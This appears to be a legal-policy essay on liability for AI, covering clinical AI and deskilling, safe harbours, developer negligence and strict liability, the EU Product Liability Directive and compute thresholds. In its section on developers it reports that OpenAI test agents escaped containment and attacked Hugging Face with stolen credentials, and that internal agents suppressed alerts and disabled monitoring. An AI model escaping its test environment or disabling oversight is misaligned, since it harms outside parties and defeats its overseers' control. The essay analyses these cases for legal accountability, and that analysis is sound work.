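Froomkin and colleagues feared that doctors would lose their skills as machines took over diagnosis. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for early signs of this in colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI to help find adenomas. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

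The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so they may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The number of colonoscopies at the centres also rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including 734 performed with AI, and doctors with more patients may look less carefully. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose skill, although they might quickly get used to letting the software direct their attention.

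AI could still be worth using even if relying on it does erode clinicians' skill. If AI raises detection by 6 points when it is on, and reliance on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, a clinic detects more overall by using it for more than half its patients. The danger is greatest when the software fails, or for patients it works badly on.

The law might do little to protect those patients. If most doctors lose the same skill, the standard for unassisted work could fall even as the standard for work with AI rises. A hospital could have its doctors practise regularly without the software, but the patients they practised on would not benefit from it. Practising on stored videos would avoid that problem but would not exercise all the skills doctors need in a live examination.

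### Protecting doctors who use AI

The American Medical Association wants to move much of the liability for AI errors away from doctors. The framework it published in October 2026 divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which set out who covers whose losses.

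The following month the association called for laws to protect doctors who use an AI product as intended. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes one situation that worries the association, in which an AI system bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis and the doctor cannot check the information it used. The association thinks the manufacturer or vendor should be responsible for the resulting harm, and possibly the health system if it required doctors to use the product.

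Doctors would gain most from the proposed liability shield, and patients could lose if no one else had to compensate them. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If a law protected the doctor as well, the patient's family might have nobody to sue. The association's proposal would avoid this only if the law also stopped vendors from using their licences to escape liability.

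The shield would probably speed up the rise of the standard, because it would protect doctors who use AI but not those who refuse to. As more doctors used AI, experts could more easily testify that competent doctors use it. But doctors with less to fear from following bad advice also have less reason to check it. The shield's effect would depend heavily on what "as intended" means. If a product's instructions required doctors to verify every result independently, few busy doctors could claim the protection.

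### Safe harbours for following guidelines

A safe harbour could protect doctors who follow an approved guideline, whether or not they use AI. It would go further than current English law, where following official guidance helps a doctor's defence but does not guarantee immunity. Doctors would know in advance what they had to do, and those who followed the guideline would have less reason to order defensive tests. Patients could no longer argue that the guideline was wrong or out of date.

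A safe harbour would slow the rise of the standard whenever guidelines lag behind the technology. If a guideline published in January 2026 did not mention AI and the next revision came in January 2029, a hospital could ignore a proven tool for three years without legal risk. The guideline could expire after a year unless experts renewed it. That would keep it more current, but experts would have to review it more often, and doctors would be less sure what they had to do.

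The same kind of rule could speed up adoption if the guideline approved AI before most hospitals used it. This would be one way to carry out Parchomovsky and Stein's proposal to treat innovations as customary. In the example of the two clinics, the early adopter would no longer pay $2 million. But if the guideline still approved the old method, the late adopter would pay nothing either. Setting an end date for the old method would give late adopters a reason to switch by then, while still protecting early adopters in the meantime.

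### Liability for hospitals and vendors

Hospitals choose, test and install AI, so making them liable puts the cost of errors on those who can do the most to prevent them. Patients would have a defendant with money, and doctors would have less to fear from lawsuits. But the American Medical Association's proposal covers AI that a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use. A hospital could reduce its risk by making the same software optional, which would leave the decision to individual doctors and might slow adoption. Holding hospitals liable for careless choices about AI, whether its use is required or optional, would remove that incentive.

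Vendors can improve the software itself. *Liability for robots II* (2022) argues on economic grounds that manufacturers should pay for harm that remains after others have taken proper care, because this would make safer machines cheaper than unsafe ones and drive the unsafe ones out of the market. For example, if two programs each cost $20 a scan to supply, but one causes $30 of such harm and the other $10, they would have to sell for about $50 and $30. Hospitals could then see from the price which program was safer. But both would cost more than $20, so some hospitals would adopt AI later, and the standard might rise more slowly.

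According to Bettelheim, hospitals find it hard to spot flaws in opaque software, so they generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well their systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Monitoring would help patients and courts as well as hospitals, since it would show whether a particular version still worked. It could make the standard of care rise faster for good tools and more slowly for bad ones.

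### Insurance terms

The American Medical Association also wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. Patients would then be more likely to collect the damages they win, even from a small vendor. However, small vendors might struggle to insure new products with no claims history, which would help larger companies that can afford the premiums. If fewer vendors compete, AI prices might fall more slowly, and so might the cost of meeting a duty to use AI.

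Doctors' insurers can encourage adoption more directly, as the Massachusetts anaesthetists' insurer did. An insurer can revise its terms each year, while a court may take several years to decide one case. Insurers can also charge more for old methods without forbidding them, so a hospital with unusually high installation costs can pay the higher premium and adopt later.

But insurers save money only when they avoid claims that patients would have won. If patients can prove causation for only a tenth of the harm that a tool prevents, preventing $50 of harm saves the insurer about $5 in damages. A $5 discount will not persuade many hospitals to buy a tool that costs $35.

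## What reasonable care requires of AI developers

Hospitals, law firms and motorists mostly use AI that other companies built. If a model causes harm, or a criminal uses it to cause harm, the victim may sue the developer. A court then has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, although only a handful of companies do comparable work.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that existing American law could already make developers pay for harm, and gives three hypothetical examples. In the first, a model writes a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. In the second, a released model hacks into bank accounts when a user asks it to make money. In the third, a criminal writes a worm using a model that lacked reasonable safeguards. Two years later, something close to the first example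 happened at OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

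Bonta's allegations imply that a careful developer would have tested dangerous models only in an environment they could not escape, whereas OpenAI's was allegedly "flawed and exploitable". It would have noticed the earlier signs that agents were getting out and using other companies' resources, which OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored for weeks. It would have discovered the attack itself instead of hearing about it from Hugging Face days later. It would also have followed its own policies and stopped testing once it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Bonta adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

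He also objects that OpenAI runs experiments without the safeguards it builds into its public models. That can be reasonable, since a developer may need to learn what a model can do without them. But an escape is then more dangerous, so the developer has to spend more on containment. If better isolation costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 0.5%, it prevents $15 million of expected harm, and the Hand formula requires it. If the model could do only a tenth of the damage, the same isolation would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm, and the formula would not require it. The standard of care for testing therefore rises with the model's abilities, even if the cost of isolation stays the same.

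Bonta's lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance and does not allege negligence. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. A ruling would not settle what OpenAI owed Hugging Face, though the evidence could help anyone who later sued for negligence. Florida's attorney general alleged negligence and strict liability in an earlier suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

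OpenAI replies that California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, which is an argument about custom. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack, and to stronger safeguards, but these later steps are weak evidence of whether it was careful in July.

### Evidence of carelessness

As in other American negligence cases, a claimant can use a developer's breach of a safety statute to help prove carelessness. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts also treat falling below industry standards as strong evidence of carelessness. Some statutes now require frontier developers to publish safety policies, so claimants will have more documents to compare with what a developer did.

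A company's own policy can show that it knew about a danger and thought a precaution was practical. If OpenAI's policy required someone to watch a test continuously and nobody did, the company could hardly claim that nobody had thought of the precaution. But American courts generally do not treat an internal rule as the legal standard. If they did, companies would promise less, because a company that promised two independent reviews and carried out one would be liable, while a rival that promised nothing and did nothing might not be.

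Developers' public warnings help claimants prove that a harm was foreseeable. Bonta notes that OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Liability for criminal misuse is less certain, because some courts protect manufacturers, including gun makers, even when misuse is foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect American states to differ on AI as they have on guns. A California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

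### Custom among a few companies

Ramakrishnan names only five leading AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If two of them already isolate their tests from the internet, a third doing the same would make this the majority practice. The other two would then find it hard to defend a test that reached computers outside the test environment.

The customary standard of care can fall just as quickly. If one company cuts a month of safety testing to release its model sooner, its rivals lose customers unless they do the same, and shorter testing soon becomes normal. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, evaluators such as the non-profit METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. If all five companies did so, OpenAI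 could argue that it had followed industry custom.

Under *The T.J. Hooper*, that argument would not decide the case, because a court can find that a whole industry has been too slow to adopt precautions. The court could also look at neighbouring industries. Security researchers routinely study computer viruses on isolated machines, and a jury might reasonably ask why a company testing AI systems that hack took less care.

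Some scholars, including Choi and Chinmayi Sharma, have suggested holding AI developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors. This could raise the standard of care if it meant that developers had to know what competent engineers know. But it could lower the standard if courts also deferred to developers as they once did to doctors, since the views of two or three lax companies might then count as a responsible body of opinion. Defenders of that deference trusted doctors to put safety ahead of profit, which is harder to assume about companies racing to release products.

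A company whose model is the first with some dangerous ability has no custom to follow. Anthropic delayed the public release of one such model because of its hacking abilities. If a rival released a similar model a week later without new safeguards, a claimant could use Anthropic's delay to show that waiting was possible, much as one towing company's use of radios showed that other tugs could have carried them. But Ramakrishnan points out that once many models have the same ability, releasing another adds less danger and may help defenders more than attackers. So the care required for an ability can fall as it spreads, even as the care required for the newest models rises.

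### Garcia and Raine

The first large group of negligence claims against frontier developers concerns chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with a chatbot and then killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. Ramakrishnan takes this as early evidence that such negligence claims can reach a jury. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury will decide whether the company was careless.

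In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. They say OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time to test the model for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that Raine already had a mental illness.

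The original timetable could be good evidence for the family, because it would show how much testing OpenAI had thought sensible. But the family must also show that more testing would have made a difference. If the dangerous behaviour appeared only after weeks of conversation, another month of short test conversations might have missed it. An expert could run longer tests on the old model if OpenAI still has it, much as an expert can run diagnostic software on an old scan.

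American judges sometimes make causation easier for claimants to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency in AI cases where the evidence of carelessness is strong. The jury doesn't have to draw that inference, though, and the developer can still offer evidence that the model would have behaved the same way after proper testing.

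### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan thinks some claimants should not have to investigate a developer's testing. If a chatbot urges a child to commit suicide, or confirms a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him, the behaviour itself suggests that the developer missed a serious danger or knowingly accepted it. He proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" under which proof of such behaviour would be enough for a jury to find the developer negligent.

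Negligence law already lets courts infer carelessness from some accidents. When a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by in *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), the court did so because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call the rule *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, that violates clear public expectations of safety, or that contradicts the developer's intentions for the model. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

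He would not apply the doctrine to every harmful answer. A chatbot may suggest a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, as a good doctor sometimes does. Or a user may say, truthfully, that he is a lawyer researching suicide cases, and then use the information to kill himself. In these cases the claimant would still need other evidence of carelessness.

A malfunction is stronger evidence of carelessness when careful developers' models rarely malfunction. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and their models malfunction ten times in every ten million conversations. If careful developers' models malfunction once in every ten million, careless developers account for 10 of every 11 malfunctions. If careful developers' models malfunction five times, that share falls to two-thirds, and if only one developer in five is also careless, it falls to one-third. A jury could still consider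 the malfunction alongside other evidence, but making the developer disprove negligence would be harder to justify. As safety methods improve, careful developers' models should malfunction less often, and a malfunction will become stronger evidence of carelessness.

Ramakrishnan also wants negligence to cover more kinds of harm. If a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, ordinary negligence law usually gives the customer no remedy because the loss is purely financial. He would require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if people did them. This duty could also matter to a company in Hugging Face's position if its only losses from an attack were staff time and clean-up expenses.

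### The case for strict liability

If a neighbour's dynamite or pet tiger injures you, the neighbour has to pay however careful he was, because the law treats blasting and keeping tigers as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating frontier AI in much the same way. Renee Henson, also a law professor, bases a related argument in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) on developers' admissions that they do not know what their technology can do.

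Weil doubts that negligence can deal with dangers that nobody knows how to predict or prevent. If no precaution would have stopped a model from misbehaving, a court cannot fault the developer for not taking one. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), about a cricket ball that hit a woman outside the ground, Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played somewhere without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all.

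These cases are an answer to Weil only when a release is too dangerous to justify. If releasing a model brings $10 billion of benefits and $1 billion of expected harm even after every sensible precaution, a court that weighs costs and benefits will find the release reasonable. The people it injures will then get nothing under negligence, though strict liability would require the developer to compensate them.

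Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do but collect only part of the benefit. For example, answering a question about medicine doses might earn the developer one cent, be worth ten cents to the public and cause two cents of harm on average. Society would gain eight cents per answer, but a strictly liable developer would lose one cent and have a reason to make the model refuse. Weil would solve this with subsidies, but a general subsidy for AI would not make answering that question profitable, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could set accurate subsidies for thousands of particular answers.

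He also thinks judges would resist Weil's approach. They have generally confined strict liability for abnormal dangers to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them, and the more common powerful models become, the harder it is to call them abnormal. Legislatures can change that, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, argued for strict liability in a model bill in July 2026. A statute limited to abnormally dangerous abilities would still have to define them. A model that can attack a power grid by itself probably qualifies, but Ramakrishnan asks whether a model that finds flaws in complicated code would qualify, or one that finds them in simple code. He thinks the only sensible way to draw the line is to weigh the risks, which negligence law already requires.

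According to Ramakrishnan's summary, *Untangling AI Liability* by Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey would put some harms under negligence and others under products liability, strict liability or no liability at all. This could spare a claimant the cost of investigating a consumer chatbot's defects without making the developer liable for every crime committed with a coding tool. But products liability covers only things that a company sells or distributes, so negligence would have to cover stolen models, models lent privately to testers, and models used only inside the company, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

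Ramakrishnan's position is closer to this than his criticism of strict liability suggests. He is open to strict products liability for the most egregious malfunctions, provided that it supplements negligence. His malfunction doctrine differs in practice because a developer could still defend itself by proving that it had been careful.

### Harm larger than the company

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability to a company that a catastrophe would bankrupt, because the company can escape liability altogether by being careful. In his example, a developer has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of harm. Without precautions, the chance of a catastrophe is 2%. The last column of the table adds the cost of each safety programme to what the developer should expect to pay under strict liability, given that it cannot lose more than $5 billion.

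| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

A strictly liable developer that cares only about money chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, if the court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer pays $50 million and owes nothing more, so it chooses that instead.

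Ramakrishnan says that negligence also encourages the comprehensive programme, but on his own numbers the incentive is too weak. The Hand formula requires this programme because it prevents $800 million more harm than the advanced programme and costs only $150 million more. Yet the comprehensive programme would cost the developer $200 million, while the basic one would cost it only $60 million, even if every court found the basic one negligent. A court that insisted on the comprehensive programme would therefore push this developer back to the basic one, and only a regulator could reliably make it do more. If the developer had $300 billion instead, strict liability alone would lead it to choose the comprehensive programme, because it could then lose the full $200 billion.

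AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes Weil's proposal to let people sue over "nearly catastrophic" AI disasters and make developers pay punitive damages for them. If there are likely to be 100 smaller accidents for every $1 trillion catastrophe of the same kind, adding $10 billion of punitive damages to each small accident would make a developer take the catastrophe into account before it happened. But the ratio is hard to estimate. If there are really 1,000 small accidents for each catastrophe, the right addition is $1 billion, and neither a jury nor an expert has much evidence for choosing between the two.

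### Reasons not to look for danger

Ramakrishnan thinks that lawsuits also give developers a reason not to investigate their models. A test that reveals a danger helps a claimant prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same problem, but regulators can often require them to test their products and report dangers. Developers of frontier models face much weaker regulation in the United States, although society depends on them to discover most of the risks.

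Strict liability would not solve this problem and could make it worse. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to let the public download a model or keep it on the company's servers. Those servers can log what each user does, so a victim of a cyberattack may be able to prove which model the attacker used. A downloaded model may leave no such record. This gives the developer a reason to choose the download under either rule, even if it is more dangerous, but under negligence a court can at least count that choice against the developer.

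A developer can also be negligent for failing to discover a risk. If four of five leading companies test whether their models help people make biological weapons, the fifth cannot easily defend itself by saying it did not know that its own model could. If none of them tests, a claimant has to persuade a court that the whole industry should have, without test results to show what the companies would have found.

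OpenAI's experience since July illustrates the dilemma. In October, Boone reports, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI cites its openness as evidence that it takes the problem seriously. Bonta uses these disclosures against the company and accuses it of withholding details of other incidents.

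One remedy would be to keep safety tests out of court, much as American evidence law generally stops claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. Developers would then have less to fear from testing, but victims would lose some of the best evidence of what the company knew. Ramakrishnan instead wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers investigate risks properly before anyone is hurt.

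### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. An injured person must prove a defect, the harm and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

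That test can become stricter as technology improves. As ordinary models get better at recognising users in crisis, people may become entitled to expect every chatbot to do so. But under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or appears later. A claimant would have to show that the chatbot was unsafe by the standards of its own time.

The directive also contains a rule similar to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. If an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer must prove otherwise. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.

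A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is much harder to prove than reasonable care, because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the company knew or what its industry usually did. An AI developer could not rely on its competitors' ignorance of a problem if a university had already published it. But a competitor's secret test results would probably not count as accessible, so secrecy in the industry could make the defence easier to prove.

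The defence also covers only defects that could not be discovered, so a supplier cannot rely on it merely because a known defect was impossible to prevent. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court applying the older directive held suppliers liable for blood infected with hepatitis C because they knew some bags would be infected, even though they could not tell which. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its chatbots occasionally encourage self-harm could not use the defence just because it could not predict in which conversation this would happen. EU countries may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

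The directive would not help a company like Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity, and it may not cover a model that a company only tests internally, because that model may never reach the market.

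Where the defence is available for a model, it depends on what was discoverable when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. A manufacturer that can still update its software may keep control for years. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore has to keep up with new research for as long as it offers the chatbot. One that lets customers download a model might argue that its control ended with the download, and that later discoveries do not count against it.

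## Which developers are covered: fixed and moving compute thresholds

Every AI developer owes the public reasonable care under negligence law, however small its models. Statutes on frontier AI add duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but only for some developers. To decide which ones, legislators have mostly used a fixed threshold, a set amount of training compute above which the extra duties apply. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to five-fold a year, so a threshold that covered a handful of models when legislators set it can cover dozens a few years later. A frontier-connected threshold would rise with the largest training run, for example by staying at one tenth of that run's compute.

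### Why legislators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends training compute as a first filter for deciding which models a law covers. Ideally, the law would select models by the harm they could do, but nobody knows that before a model exists, and researchers disagree about how to test for it afterwards. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and so more dangerous if criminals misuse them or if they fail while many people rely on them. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies.

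*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters (the values a model uses to process each piece of text) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25.

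A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 chips would take about 13 weeks to reach 10^25 operations. The two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, so they can distinguish a frontier model from a small one but can't settle a dispute about a model near the threshold.

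Compute is still a crude measure of danger, as Heim and Koessler accept. They would use it to decide which developers must notify a regulator and test their models, then use the test results to decide which precautions are necessary. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) criticises the EU's reliance on a single number as a departure from technologically neutral law.

Legislators also have to decide which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run because, when they wrote, later training usually added about 1% to the total. But they report that improvements made after the main run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Their case for leaving out later training has since weakened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes the growing importance of reinforcement learning, a form of later training, and of letting a finished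 model compute for longer on each question. The EU and California count later training, but neither counts the operations a model performs when it answers users.

### The lines in force

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | None | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | None | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
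| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 | $500 million for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |

According to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025), the EU's lower compute threshold applies to models that can generate language. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* sets the higher threshold at 10^25 training operations. A general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer takes on further duties. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

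The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In 2026, Illinois legislators working on SB 315 and the drafters of a federal bill also had to decide which developers to cover. A federal statute could replace the state thresholds with a single national one.

California reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. This spares small companies, which can afford less, but revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, spend it on one training run and have no revenue. It would owe only the lighter duties, although its model might be as dangerous as OpenAI's. Revenue is not a factor in the Hand formula, so if the danger justifies the cost of isolating OpenAI's tests, it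 justifies the same cost for a start-up whose model is equally dangerous.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, used a threshold of $100 million in training costs, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but the governor vetoed it. The amount of compute that a dollar threshold allows changes with the price of compute. If the price halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations, and a developer can train a larger model without crossing the threshold.

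### How many models each line covers

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the effect of both kinds of threshold. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes based on the pattern of 296 models from 2017 to 2023. Roughly 90% of the compute used to train those models went to ones within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median results, with 90% intervals for the last year.

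| Year | All models above 10^25 by year's end | All models above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 | 31 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The gap between 165 models and 15 overstates the difference between the two thresholds, because the first figure includes every model released to date and the second only one year's new models. In 2028 the fixed threshold of 10^25 would add about 48 models, roughly three times as many as the moving threshold. The rest of the gap consists of older models.

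The figures in the last column also stay steady largely because of the method. Suppose the largest run uses 15% of all training compute, models within a factor of ten of it use 90%, and those models average 40% of its size. Then there must be 15 of them (90 ÷ (15 × 0.4)), whether total compute doubles or grows tenfold. The historical numbers vary more. Kumar and Manning counted 7 such models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their figure for 2024 is 31 because the largest run that year was no bigger than the previous year's, which let more companies catch up. A moving threshold therefore keeps the number manageable only while someone continues to train much larger models.

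Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that might have. Its list runs to mid-2025, when Kumar and Manning's forecast would have been about 34, halfway between 23 and 45. The close match is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because they built their forecast on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2027 projection is about 10 in the slower scenario and about 80 in the faster one.

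None of these forecasts gives the exact number of models a regulator will have to deal with. Some Chinese models never reach the European market, and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose. On the other hand, companies that modify existing models may acquire duties of their own.

Counting models also exaggerates the number of companies involved. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A regulator can review a company's testing procedures once and check several models against them.

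The EU's regulator is small. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Commission's AI Office has 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team. If that team had to follow 165 models, each person would cover more than four, whereas 15 new models a year would leave two or three people for each. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

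### GPT-4 under a fixed and a moving line

OpenAI's GPT-4 is an example of how fixed and moving thresholds can give different results. The table is based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and on the assumption that both thresholds had existed since the model's release.

| Date | Largest known run | Moving line, at one tenth | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) under the moving line | GPT-4 under a fixed line of 10^25 |
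|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered |
| February 2025 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered |

Under a moving threshold, GPT-4 dropped out of coverage in February 2025 because another company, xAI, trained a much bigger model, even though GPT-4 itself had not changed. The same training run would also have removed Llama 3.1 from coverage, although anyone can download that model and Meta cannot recall it.

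A very large training run can also raise the moving threshold enough to exempt new models from the start. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a week after Grok-3, was one of the most capable models of its day, but Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, puts it below the moving threshold. Epoch AI thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so without the developer's own number nobody could be sure whether the model was above or below the threshold.

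Epoch AI gives numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of the 33 models on its list. All 25 meet the EU's fixed threshold, but only six would have exceeded the moving threshold that Grok-3 set. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's median projection assumes, a model that sets the record stays within a factor of ten of the largest run for about 18 months.

Whether a model drops out of coverage depends on when the regulator applies the test. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time and applying it to models trained in that period. If coverage then lasted for the life of the model, GPT-4 would have stayed covered, but a company that trained an exact copy in spring 2025 would not have been covered, even though the two models would have been equally dangerous.

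### Capability below the line

A dangerous ability can spread to models below either a fixed or a moving compute threshold. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more companies can afford to train a model with a given ability, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The companies that spend the most also get more for their money, which the paper calls the performance effect, so these companies still tend to reach new abilities first.

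A moving threshold therefore covers the companies most likely to discover a dangerous ability, and can give a government early warning of it. It misses companies that reach the same ability two years later with less compute, and a fixed threshold eventually misses them too. Suppose that each year better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability, while the compute used in the largest training run quadruples. An ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026. A regulator would have to cut the threshold to an eighth of its 2023 level to keep covering that ability, but raise it 64-fold to keep covering only the frontier.

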